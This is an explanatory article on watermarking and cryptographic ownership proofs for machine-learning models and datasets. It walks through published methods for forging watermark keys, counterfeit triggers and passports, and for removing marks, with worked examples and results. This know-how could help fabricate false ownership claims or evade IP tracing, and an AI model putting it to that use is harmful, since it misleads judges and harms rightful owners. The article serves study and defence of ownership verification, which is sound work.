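# Multi-bit watermarks and cryptographic proofs of ownership for machine-learning models and datasets

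## What does a watermark prove about who owns a model or dataset?

A digital watermark is a hidden change to a file that lets its owner recognise it later. Publishers have long watermarked images and text, and since about 2017 researchers have watermarked machine-learning models and their training datasets. The motive is financial, since training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, 2026), while copying a finished model costs next to nothing. A watermark does not stop the copying. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, grants that owners may be unable to prevent theft altogether, and asks how they can trace a stolen copy back to themselves.

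Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a language model (the numbers it learns in training) and a dataset of questions with carefully written answers, both under a licence that forbids commercial use. A year later, a rival starts selling a chatbot that makes the same odd mistakes as the lab's model. The lab says the rival took its work, and the rival says it trained from scratch on public text. The lab is the claimant, the rival is the accused, and the judge is whoever decides between them, whether a court, an arbitrator or a website that hosts models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three parties and stresses that the claimant may be the dishonest one, a possibility most earlier schemes neglected.

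Disputes over copied AI technology do happen. An analysis by an entity called HonestAGI found an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, and Huawei's researchers replied a day later that they had not built on another manufacturer's model (Reuters, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*). In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of maliciously copying American technology (Reuters, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*).

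### Where the mark sits, and who can check it

The lab can hide a mark in the weights, in the model's responses to particular inputs, or in the dataset.

The usual starting point for watermarking a model's weights is a 2017 scheme by Uchida and colleagues, which Boenisch counts as the first explicit watermarking scheme for neural networks. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Uchida and colleagues add a second term, so that training minimises *L* = *L*<sub>O</sub> + *λL*<sub>R</sub>, where *L*<sub>O</sub> is the ordinary loss, *L*<sub>R</sub> measures how far some chosen weights are from encoding a given string of bits, and *λ* sets how strongly training favours that string. To read the string back, the lab multiplies the chosen weights by a secret matrix and turns each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. The same matrix, called the watermark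 key, is needed to embed the string.

Watermarks in a model's responses rely on triggers, which are inputs, or patterns added to inputs, that make the marked model respond in a preset way. In 2018, Adi and colleagues trained an image classifier on abstract pictures with randomly assigned classes. For the lab's language model, a trigger might be a nonsense phrase that always draws the same unlikely reply. Ordinary users never type the phrase, so they notice nothing.

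To mark the dataset, the lab alters some of the examples before publication in a way that detectably changes any model trained on them. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. Backdoor watermarking adds examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. Domain watermarking teaches it to correctly classify some unusual examples that other models get wrong. "Radioactive data" shifts examples slightly in feature space, the model's internal representation of its inputs, which leaves a statistical trace after training. In each case the judge examines the accused's model, since the accused is unlikely to show anyone its training data.

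How the judge checks for a watermark depends on access to the model. White-box verification uses the model's weights, while black-box verification only queries the model. A mark in the weights requires white-box verification, but the rival in the example sells a chatbot and has no reason to publish the model behind it. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) assumes that owners can get the weights through court-ordered disclosure or a grey-market purchase, which is a strong assumption at the start of a dispute. The judge can check triggers with only a customer account and, as Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on false claims, without the accused knowing.

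Watermarks on a model's outputs are different from marks on the model itself. In the best-known scheme, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, the software nudges the model towards green ones, and a detector counts them. The count helps to show whether a text came from a particular service. It does little to help a lab prove that a rival has its weights, because the rival can run them without the nudging software. A model trained on marked text can also learn to favour green words. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) warns courts that a mark in a text may come from direct generation, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or deliberate forgery.

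A fingerprint, by contrast, is a trait that a model already has without anyone embedding it. The HonestAGI analysis was titled "Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs", according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey describes a method of that name, which computes statistics of the attention weights in every layer and compares the resulting sequences between two models. Fingerprints don't reduce accuracy, and they work on models already released. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, add that they suit owners who have no right to modify the model. But a fingerprint shows only how similar two models are, and it can't carry a name or a message. The literature uses the term loosely. For example, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses "fingerprinting" for a signal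 that its method deliberately trains into the model, which is a watermark by the definitions here.

### Present or absent, or a message

A judge can only find a zero-bit watermark present or absent, and decides which with a statistical test. Suppose the lab plants 20 triggers in its model, each meant to make the model pick a preset option out of ten, and suppose the lab drew each preset option at random. A model that never had the mark will match a preset option one time in ten, so we expect about two matches out of 20. The rival's chatbot matches 12. The chance of 12 or more matches without the mark is about 6 in 100 million. This p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis, here "this model never had the mark", is true, not the probability that the rival is innocent.

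The calculation requires no knowledge of how unmarked models behave, because the only randomness it uses is the lab's draw of the options. It is therefore valid only if the lab really drew them at random. If the lab chose its "preset" options after trying the triggers on the rival's chatbot, or on other models that tend to give the same answers, the 12 matches are not evidence for its claim. The judge cannot tell from the matches alone whether the lab did this.

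In practice, copying also damages marks, so the judge needs a threshold below a perfect score. Liu and colleagues compare three ways of setting it: at the highest score among independently trained models, at the lowest score among known copies, or at an average over both groups. If the threshold is too low, the judge may rule against innocent developers whose models happen to score well, and if it is too high, a thief can avoid being caught by slightly weakening the mark. Liu and colleagues recommend that the judge set the threshold before anyone makes a claim.

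To check a multi-bit watermark, the judge reads a message, called the payload, from the model and compares it with the message the claimant says it embedded. The share of bits read back wrongly is the bit error rate. Uchida's procedure reads each bit from the sign of a product computed from the weights, so it returns a string of bits from every model, marked or not. On an unmarked model, about half of the bits will agree with any message chosen in advance. A payload is therefore evidence only if it agrees with a message the claimant had already fixed, and an accidental match becomes less likely as that message gets longer.

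A payload can name the owner, or it can differ from copy to copy and so show who leaked the model. In early 2024, an unannounced model called "Miqu" appeared online. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, had confirmed that an employee of an early customer leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old model (quantised means stored at lower numerical precision). If each copy carried a separate customer number, a single reading would point to the customer, whereas a zero-bit mark shared by all copies would show only that the model was Mistral's.

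### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When the lab tells the judge "that model is ours", it may mean any of these:

- This model carries my mark.
- This model derives from my model.
- The rival trained this model on my data.
- I hold the legal rights.

A watermark test supports only the claim that the model carries the mark. Any further conclusion, such as who owns the model, is an inference, and different inferences can be wrong for different reasons.

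If the lab put a unique mark into its model's weights and the same message turns up in the rival's weights, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Triggers are weaker evidence of copying, because the rival may never have touched the lab's model. It may instead have trained on the lab's published dataset, if that contained the trigger examples, or on the answers of the lab's chatbot. Some tests do not try to distinguish these routes. Dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that Liu and colleagues examined, counts a model as stolen if its developer used the same training data, even if the developer trained it independently.

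It is hard to prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset because this requires knowing how the model would have behaved without that data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers tests that look for signs of training on the owner's text, such as an unusually low loss on it. To convince a judge, the owner must show that such a test rarely gives a false positive, which would mean retraining the accused developer's model without the text. Comparing the text with unpublished alternatives does not help much. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name by lot, and a developer removed every page of the *Harry Potter* books from its training set, the model would still have a lower loss on "Harry Potter" than on the rejected "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries all use the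 published name.

A random mark placed in the data in advance avoids the problem. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks all 10<sup>9</sup> possible numbers by the probability the accused's model assigns to each. If the number had no effect on training, it is no more likely than any other to rank high, so the chance that it is among the first *k* is at most *k*/10<sup>9</sup>. The bound holds only if the publisher drew the number uniformly at random and the number did not influence the training set in any other way. The second condition would fail if readers quoted the number elsewhere.

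Watermarks that a model reproduces by accident are less clear evidence. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) recounts an argument by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on Getty's library without permission, because pictures it generated contain Getty's visible watermark. The watermark is good evidence that the model learned from pictures bearing it, but it does not by itself show where the developer got them.

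Proof that one model derives from another does not settle whether anyone's legal rights were violated. In March 2026 a developer intercepted network traffic from a coding tool sold by the company Cursor and found a model name revealing that the tool's new Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed it within hours. But according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Kimi's licence permitted commercial use, and Cursor had access through an authorised partner of Moonshot, though it may have fallen short of the licence's attribution terms. Cursor's admission established as much as any watermark could have, but it did not show that Cursor had stolen the model. Cursor also attributed about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 to Kimi and the rest to its own training, so one model can derive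 from another even when most of the computing was someone else's.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether a model's weights are a copy of the works used to train it. Even if a lab could prove perfectly that a rival used its dataset, a judge would still have to decide that question.

### Removal, ambiguity attacks and false claims

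An accused person who did copy the model may try to remove the watermark by altering the model until the mark can no longer be read. Boenisch lists several ways to do this, including further training, pruning or rounding the weights, and distillation, but observes that a thief with enough data to remove a mark this way may have less reason to steal the model.

In an ambiguity attack, the owner's mark survives, but the attacker produces a second mark that passes the same test on the same model. The attacker either embeds a new payload in the copied weights or searches for a key under which the existing weights decode to the attacker's name, then tells the judge that the owner copied the model. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes the outcome as "dual watermarks and conflicting ownership claims".

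In a false claim, the rival did train its model from scratch, but the lab presents evidence that makes the model look stolen. For example, the lab might use triggers that almost any competent model would answer in the "preset" way.

Cryptography offers little protection against watermark removal because it cannot stop people from altering weights they hold. It can help more against ambiguity attacks and false claims, which both depend on choosing evidence to fit the model, because cryptographic tools can restrict when and how a claimant chooses it. The rest of the discussion covers these two threats.

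### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone can recompute the string from the file, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to find a file that produces a given string. The lab can therefore identify a model of many gigabytes by a single line of text.

A commitment is a short value that binds its owner to a secret, which the owner can reveal later for others to check. The lab might publish a hash of its watermark key and some random digits. This reveals nothing about the key and prevents the lab from substituting a different one later. A timestamp is a record that others can check to confirm that the commitment existed at a given time.

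To make a digital signature, the lab signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message in the lab's name. Linking the public key to the lab as an organisation requires an outside record, such as a public register.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a judge that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The lab could use one to show that the rival's weights yield the lab's payload under the key the lab committed to, without revealing that key. The proof's soundness protects the rival, because a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted.

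## How are simple watermark claims forged?

Suppose the lab reads its payload from the rival's weights, and the rival responds by reading its own payload from the same file. Under the first scheme for marking weights, the rival can prepare this response in about a minute without changing any weights. A similar trick works against marked datasets, but the result is weaker evidence there than it seems.

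### Solving for a key

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, worked with image classifiers. They took one layer and averaged its weights across the layer's filters, so that nobody could disturb the mark by reordering the filters. In the layer they used most, this left a list *w* of 576 numbers. The secret matrix that serves as the watermark key, *X*, has one row for each payload bit. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in row *j* by the matching weight and adds up the products:

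*b<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To embed a payload, Uchida and colleagues kept *X* fixed and trained the weights until every sum had the right sign. The mark barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, a network with a 256-bit payload had an error rate of 7.97%, against 8.04% without one. All 256 bits survived when they deleted 65% of the layer's weights. They tested whether further training and compression would erase a mark, but not whether someone else could claim one. They wrote that *X* "can be an arbitrary matrix", and this freedom to choose *X* is enough to forge a claim.

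The forger swaps the roles, keeping the weights fixed and solving for *X*. Take a model with four weights, (1, −2, 2, 1), and a three-bit payload. The lab's key has the rows (2, 0, 1, 1), (1, 2, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1, 1), which give the sums 5, −4 and 5, so the lab reads 101. The rival wants to read 011. It draws three rows at random, works out each sum, and reverses the signs of any row that gives the wrong bit:

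| Bit wanted | Random row | Sum | Row in the forged key | Sum | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0, 2) | 5 | (−1, 1, 0, −2) | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 1, −1, 1) | −3 | (0, −1, 1, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The rival can forge the claim without the lab's key and without removing the lab's payload. The method works for any message and any model whose weights are not all zero, watermarked or not, because each bit has its own row of the key, which has to satisfy only one inequality. In the layer that Uchida and colleagues used, a 256-bit key has 147,456 entries, which together have to satisfy only 256 inequalities.

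If the claimant fixed both the key and the message in advance, and each bit read from an unmarked model is a fair coin toss, all 256 bits will match with a probability of only about one in 10<sup>77</sup>, so a match is strong evidence. But a claimant who chooses the key after seeing the weights can always make every bit match. A longer payload does not prevent this, because the forger only has to add one row to the key for each extra bit. Using an old message does not prevent it either. Even if a rival's company name has been in a public register for decades, the rival can still solve for a key that extracts that name from the weights.

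The judge cannot tell a forged key from an honest one by its entries if the forger draws them from a normal distribution, as Uchida and colleagues did, and the message is a random-looking string. A number and its negative are equally likely in that distribution, so reversing the signs of some rows leaves the key's distribution unchanged. The forger can also move the sums by adding a multiple of the weights to a row. This undermines the check that Uchida and colleagues thought made an unmarked network easy to recognise, which is that its sums scatter around zero, whereas those of a marked network lie well clear of zero on the correct side. In the example, adding half of (1, −2, 2, 1) to the last row gives (1.5, −1, 2, −0.5) and raises its sum from 2 to 7. With 576 weights and key entries that have a standard deviation of 1, the forger can shift a sum by five of its own standard deviations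 by changing each entry in the row by about 0.2 on average.

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, gave the first full treatment of ambiguity attacks for neural networks. The idea came from image watermarking, where researchers had already shown how to derive a second mark from a marked image. Fan and colleagues concluded from that work that a robust mark does not necessarily establish ownership. They count an ambiguity attack as successful only if the counterfeit mark passes verification and the model performs as well as before.

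Fan and colleagues forged a watermark in Uchida's scheme. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted a counterfeit key by gradient descent until it read out a 256-bit message of their choice. This took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the model's training time, and required no training data. Verification accepted both the real and counterfeit marks, with every bit correct. Both marks also survived when the model was retrained for two other image-classification tasks, so the owner could not expect retraining to remove only the counterfeit.

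A second mark doesn't always lead to a deadlock. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) consider a thief who trains a second mark into the copied weights but fails to erase the first. The lab can then show the judge a version with only its own mark, while the thief has no version with only the thief's. This is a good argument against marks added by changing the weights, but it fails against a solved key, because that key also reads the rival's message from the lab's original file. Boenisch concludes that a mark with no tie to its owner's identity may help the owner recognise a copy but is of little use in convincing a third party.

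### Counterfeit triggers

Fan and colleagues also forged trigger pictures for the watermark of Adi and colleagues. They picked random pictures, assigned each a random class, and added faint noise. Without changing the model, they then adjusted the noise until the model put every picture in its assigned class, which took 100 seconds of computing. The forged pictures looked like ordinary triggers and passed the owner's test with a perfect score.

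Retraining damaged both sets of triggers. After Fan and colleagues retrained the model on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, it still gave the preset answer to 25.0% of the real triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones. After retraining on Caltech-101, another image dataset, the figures were 43.6% and 46.8%. These gaps are too small to mean much, so the judge has no reason to prefer the real set.

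The forger may not need to adjust each picture separately. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined a watermark for encoders, which are models that turn pictures into numerical summaries for other models to use. The watermark makes any classifier built on the encoder mislabel pictures that carry a trigger. Lv and colleagues computed a single patch that confuses the encoder when pasted onto pictures, and it passed as the watermark 92.32% of the time on average. This forgery was possible because the watermark required only that the classifier be wrong, which can be achieved in many ways.

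Fan and colleagues generalised their two attacks into the proposition that an ambiguity attack always exists if a model's accuracy does not depend on the mark that the claimant presents. Their proof constructs the attack by freezing the weights and searching for a key or triggers that minimise the verification error. The arithmetic above guarantees that this search succeeds against Uchida's scheme. The proof doesn't guarantee success for triggers, though the search worked when they tried it. The proposition also assumes that the judge will accept any key. Yao and colleagues avoid the attack without making accuracy depend on the mark. They compute the message from the key with a hash function, so any change to the key also scrambles the message.

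### The passport defence

Fan and colleagues instead made the model's accuracy depend on the key. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which multiply each channel of the signal by a scale factor *γ* and add an offset *β*. Ordinarily the model learns *γ* and *β* and stores them with its other weights. Fan and colleagues replaced some of these layers with "passport layers", which compute *γ* and *β* from the neighbouring weights and a secret input, the passport. With the wrong passport, the layer computes the wrong *γ* and *β*, and the model stops working.

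The passport layers also carry a payload, with one bit stored in the sign of each scale factor. During training, an extra loss term pushes each scale factor to be positive or negative, as the owner chooses. A layer with 256 channels holds 256 bits, or 32 characters of text. To verify a claim, the judge installs the claimant's passport layers in the disputed model, reads the signs, and measures the accuracy. A forger must therefore find a passport that keeps the model accurate, which is much harder than solving a set of separate inequalities.

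Early results suggested that passports were hard to forge. On CIFAR-10, random passports reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues then gave the forger all the original training data and let it search for good scale factors with the weights frozen. The best forged accuracy was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, compared with about 91% and 95% for the genuine passports. Training took more than twice as long for the version in which the owner keeps the passport private and ordinary users run the model without it.

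The defence held for about four years. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, noticed that the earlier search had failed for a particular reason: in training, a scale factor rarely crosses zero, so the search stayed close to the signs where it began. They inserted a small trainable network after the scale factors, which let the signs flip freely, and trained it together with the scale factors and the offsets. The forger needed the stolen weights and at most 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 they got these results:

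| Model | Passport layers | Accuracy, genuine passport | Accuracy, forged | Signature bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30% | 92.87% | 38.55% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.79% |

The forger did not need pictures from the owner's training set. In a separate test with 10,000 similar pictures that the owner had never used, the forged version reached 92.17%, compared with 93.12% for the genuine one. The two versions differed in 92% of the signature bits.

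The attack has limits. On Caltech-256, a harder dataset, accuracy fell from 55.43% to 47.85% with ten passport layers, and a strict judge might reject a claim because of that drop. Chen and colleagues also kept whatever signs training gave the scale factors, so the forger did not choose the message in the forged signature. And the attack produces scale factors directly, so if a judge demanded the passport itself, the forger would have to find an input that generates them. Still, Chen and colleagues found substitutes that kept the model accurate, contradicting the claim on which the defence relied.

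Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, review the later passport schemes and describe a second weakness, which someone who has seen the real passport, such as a licensed customer, can exploit. A passport contains far more numbers than a signature has bits, so this person can find a very different passport that yields the same signature and keeps the model accurate. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt the original design in an AlexNet with the common form of normalisation, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 68.79% to 32.70% in the version that ordinary users run. A later design removed most of this loss by adding a small network inside the passport layer.

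Designers remedied both weaknesses by computing the signature as a hash of the passport instead of letting the owner choose it freely, so a substitute passport no longer matches the signs in the model. Xu and colleagues report that two schemes had already done this, and *CHIP* uses a special hash that lets the owner issue many customer passports for one signature. After this change, the hash protected passports from forgery, and the link to accuracy became an additional check.

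One of these later schemes, *Steganographic Passport* (2024), was tested against a version of Chen and colleagues' attack in which the forger had 10% of the training data and both the public and private parts of the model. Mean accuracy with the forged passport was 57.91% for ResNet-18 and 14.48% for AlexNet, the lowest and therefore best results among the schemes compared.

*SEAL* (2025) applied the idea to language models. It hides a passport in a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a large model. A forged passport had to be more than 60% similar to the real one before the adapter's score on commonsense questions came close enough to pass, and *SEAL* concludes that nobody could reach that similarity without knowing the real passport. This argument is convincing against guessing, but Chen and colleagues found their substitutes by training, and those substitutes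 worked without resembling the original.

### A second trigger for a marked dataset

Suppose the lab put a backdoor watermark in its dataset by adding a trigger to some of the pictures and changing their labels to one target class. The lab queries the rival's model, finds that it responds to the trigger, and accuses the rival of using the dataset. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the rival can respond with a forged watermark.

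They assume that the rival did train on the dataset, still has a copy, and learns of the mark only when the accusation arrives. The rival then proceeds as follows:

1. It searches the dataset for marked pictures. Triggers leave unusual high-frequency patterns, which software can detect.
2. It shows the marked pictures to its own model and notes which class the model returns. That is the target class.
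3. It removes the marked pictures and trains a second, clean model on the rest.
4. It trains a small generator to turn random noise into a new trigger. One part of the training loss rewards triggers to which the accused model responds as it does to the lab's trigger. The other part rewards triggers that the clean model ignores, as it ignores the lab's.
5. It runs the lab's own statistical test with the new trigger and shows the judge the result.

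In experiments on CIFAR-10, the software was 90.2% accurate at detecting the simplest kind of trigger, a small patch of pixels, and between 99.1% and 100% accurate for the other five kinds. Training the generator took 500 steps on a single graphics processor.

Li and colleagues tested six watermarking methods on CIFAR-10 and on 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a larger collection, using two network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They tried two of the methods with two trigger shapes each, which makes 32 combinations in all. In each case the lab's test compares the probability that the model gives the target class with and without the trigger, and the null hypothesis is that the trigger makes no difference. The table shows the *p*-values from this test and the share of pictures on which each trigger worked:

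| Trigger, dataset and model | *p*, owner's trigger | *p*, forged trigger | Success, owner's | Success, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−173</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−173</sup> | 100% | 100% |
| Blended line, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−54</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>−121</sup> | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Near-invisible pattern, CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 3.7 × 10<sup>−184</sup> | 8.8 × 10<sup>−115</sup> | 100% | 99.2% |
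| Blended line, ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>−25</sup> | 81.0% | 86.9% |

Across all 32 combinations, the forged triggers worked on between 86.9% and 100% of pictures. Li and colleagues draw attention to the cases where the forged trigger has the smaller *p*-value, but I don't think the difference between one chance in 10<sup>54</sup> and one in 10<sup>121</sup> matters, because either trigger passes any threshold a judge might set.

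The results were weaker when the model returned only a label, not probabilities. For the blended line on ImageNet with ResNet-18, the label-only test gave a *p*-value of 1 for both the owner's trigger and the forger's, so the forgery failed, but the owner could not have supported an accusation either.

Li and colleagues also give a theorem that any dataset watermark is open to forgery if the judge checks it only through the model's behaviour. In their argument, two triggers are equivalent for a model if, on every input, they are equally likely to produce the target class. Suppose the accused finds a trigger that is equivalent to the owner's, looks different from it, and affects clean models no more than the owner's does. The test result depends only on the model's responses, so it follows the same distribution for both triggers, and the test cannot distinguish them.

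This is true, but the theorem assumes nearly all of it. It doesn't show that an equivalent trigger exists for any given model, or that the accused can find one. The experiments don't quite show this either, because the definition requires equal probabilities on every input, and the two triggers had different success rates, 81.0% and 86.9%. The experiments do show that a rival can usually find a trigger close enough to pass the same test, which is enough to forge a claim.

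It is less clear how far that finding extends. All the models were image classifiers, and the owner had marked a tenth of the dataset, so detection software had many marked examples to find. Li and colleagues say that forgery works less well once detection accuracy drops below about 80%, and that they have not tried it on datasets with several independent marks. There is also reason to be cautious about the clean-model figures, because in most rows the forged trigger's average effect on the clean model equals that of the owner's trigger to two significant digits. That would be a strange coincidence if the two triggers were measured separately.

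### What a forged trigger rebuts

Suppose the figures are right and clean models respond to neither trigger. The lab accused the rival of training on its dataset because the rival's model responds to the lab's trigger and clean models do not. Forging a second trigger changes neither fact, since the forger does not alter the accused model, and it doesn't provide an innocent explanation for the model's response to the lab's trigger.

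The forged trigger also depends on the lab's. It leads to the same class because the rival made it by imitating the model's response to the lab's trigger. If anything, a rival that produces such a trigger shows that it has a copy of the dataset.

So a forged trigger is evidence only against the narrower claim that only the lab could have a working trigger for this model. That matters if the rival says instead that it planted the backdoor itself, using its own trigger, and that the lab later worked out a second trigger from the rival's model and built a "marked" dataset around it. Li and colleagues' experiments make this account more plausible by showing that one working trigger can lead to another.

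Still, the rival is better placed to forge than the lab. It has the model's weights, so it can train its generator by gradient descent, which involves computing how each small change to the trigger affects the model's output. The lab can only query the rival's model, so it would have to estimate those effects from the answers. It would also have to start from a trigger that works, and according to the rival, the only such trigger is the rival's secret.

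Proof that outsiders downloaded the marked dataset before the rival trained its model would refute the rival's story. But Li and colleagues observe that most owners distribute datasets through a plain web link and keep no record that others could check, so they recommend a timestamp.

A judge without reliable dates could still run an experiment. The rival claims to have planted its own trigger, so it should be able to produce the training data containing that trigger. The judge could train one new model on that data and another on the lab's dataset, then try both triggers on each. If the lab's trigger works only on the model trained on the lab's data, the rival's data cannot explain why the rival's original model responds to the lab's trigger. Li and colleagues tested each forged trigger on the model it was made for and on a clean one, so we do not know from their results whether a forged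 trigger would work on a newly trained model. The experiment takes little compute for small image classifiers, but for a large language model it could mean repeating much of the original training.

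## How many bits does a claim need, and how many can a model carry?

A claimant who is allowed to solve for a key after seeing the weights can make a payload of any length match. If the judge accepts only a payload and key fixed without reference to the disputed model, a longer payload makes an innocent model less likely to match by chance and makes a forger search longer for a key that works. Each error the judge tolerates, to allow for damage to the mark, makes a chance match more likely.

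### The chance of an accidental match

Take a payload of *n* bits, of which the judge allows up to *t* to be wrong. If the claimant drew the payload at random, or if a random key makes each bit a fair coin toss, as in Uchida's scheme, the string read from an unmarked model is equally likely to differ from the payload in any of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible patterns. The number of patterns with exactly *i* errors is C(*n*, *i*), the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of *n*. The chance of an accidental match is therefore

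*P* = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *t*)] / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

With the three-bit payload 101 and one error allowed, the judge accepts four of the eight possible strings (101, 001, 111 and 100), so half of all unmarked models pass.

A shorter formula is handy for long payloads:

*P* ≈ 2<sup>−*n*(1 − *H*(*t*/*n*))</sup>, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

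*H* is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is one half. The formula comes from setting *p* = *t*/*n* and considering a noisy channel that flips each bit with probability *p*. The channel outputs a given string with *i* errors with probability *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>. When *p* is below one half, the least likely strings that the judge accepts are those with exactly *t* errors, and each has probability 2<sup>−*nH*(*p*)</sup>. The probabilities of all accepted strings add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2<sup>*nH*(*p*)</sup> of them. The approximation therefore never understates the chance of a match.

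| Payload bits | Errors allowed | Chance of an accidental match | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 32 | 3 | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 256 | 30 | 2<sup>−126</sup> | 2<sup>−122.6</sup> |
| 256 | 29 | 2<sup>−129</sup> | 2<sup>−125.5</sup> |

Cryptographers often ask for a chance no greater than 2<sup>−128</sup>. A 256-bit payload meets that standard with 29 errors but not with 30.

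The coin-toss assumption can be tested. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) embedded four 32-bit payloads in a small language model and tried to read each with 50 wrong keys. They accepted a reading if at least 75% of the bits were correct, which allows up to eight errors. The formula gives a wrong key a 0.35% chance of passing, and one of their 200 attempts passed, about what chance would produce. In the same test on an earlier scheme, ELLMark, 176 of the 200 attempts passed. A wrong key evidently recovered much of the real payload, so a good reading did not show that the claimant held the right key.

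### Searching for a key

*P* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a forger who has the weights can try many keys in private and show the judge only the one that passes. The chance of a success in *K* tries is at most *K* × *P*, and the forger needs about 1/*P* tries on average. The forger can still search this way when a scheme computes its key with a hash function, which prevents anyone from solving for a key directly.

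Trying a key takes little computation. With the 576 weights in Uchida's scheme, reading 32 bits takes 18,432 multiplications, so a graphics processor that does ten trillion multiplications a second could try more than 500 million keys per second. It would find a 32-bit match with three errors in a few thousandths of a second. A 64-bit match with no errors would take 25,000 such processors about a month. A 256-bit match with 30 errors would take them more than 10<sup>18</sup> years.

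A loose threshold also helps the forger when each try is slow. LineageMark uses a hash of the key to select weights, so a forger has to search for a suitable key. Reading a payload took 39 seconds on the largest model Zhang and colleagues used, which has 1.3 billion parameters. At 286 tries, a forger would need about three hours on one processor to find a key under which the model yields 75% of a payload the forger chose. If the judge allowed only three errors, the search would take about a year on one processor, or a day on 350 of them.

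The chance of a false match also grows when an honest judge tests many candidates. Suppose the lab has 200 customers, each with a separate key, and the judge tries every key on a model that was never marked. At the 75% threshold, there is a 50% chance that at least one key passes.

Short payloads are useful for telling licensees apart. If the lab already knows that a leaked model is its own, perhaps from a longer mark shared by all copies, it only has to identify the customer who had that copy. Sixteen bits are enough to give each of a thousand customers a payload that differs from every other in at least four places, so a payload with one misread bit still identifies the right customer. Without that prior knowledge, a match would be weak evidence that the model is the lab's. Each customer's payload, with one error allowed, matches 17 of the 65,536 possible strings, so an unrelated model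 would have about a one in four chance of matching at least one customer.

### Correcting errors

The owner can prepare for errors with an error-correcting code instead of counting them afterwards. The code adds redundant bits to the message so that valid strings, called codewords, differ from one another in many places. The reader then replaces a damaged string with the nearest codeword. If every two codewords differ in at least *d* places, the reader can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

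The Hamming (7,4) code, for example, turns every four message bits into seven and can correct one error in each group of seven. A model that can hold 16 bits has room for two groups, so it carries a message of only eight bits.

The redundant bits do not strengthen the evidence. Every seven-bit string lies within one error of exactly one of the 16 Hamming codewords, so an unmarked model yields any given four-bit message with a chance of 1 in 16, the same as for four plain bits with no errors allowed. If a share *p* of the *n* embedded bits comes back wrong, the entropy formula limits even the best possible code to about *n*(1 − *H*(*p*)) reliable message bits. That is 81% of the embedded bits at a 3% error rate and 53% at 10%.

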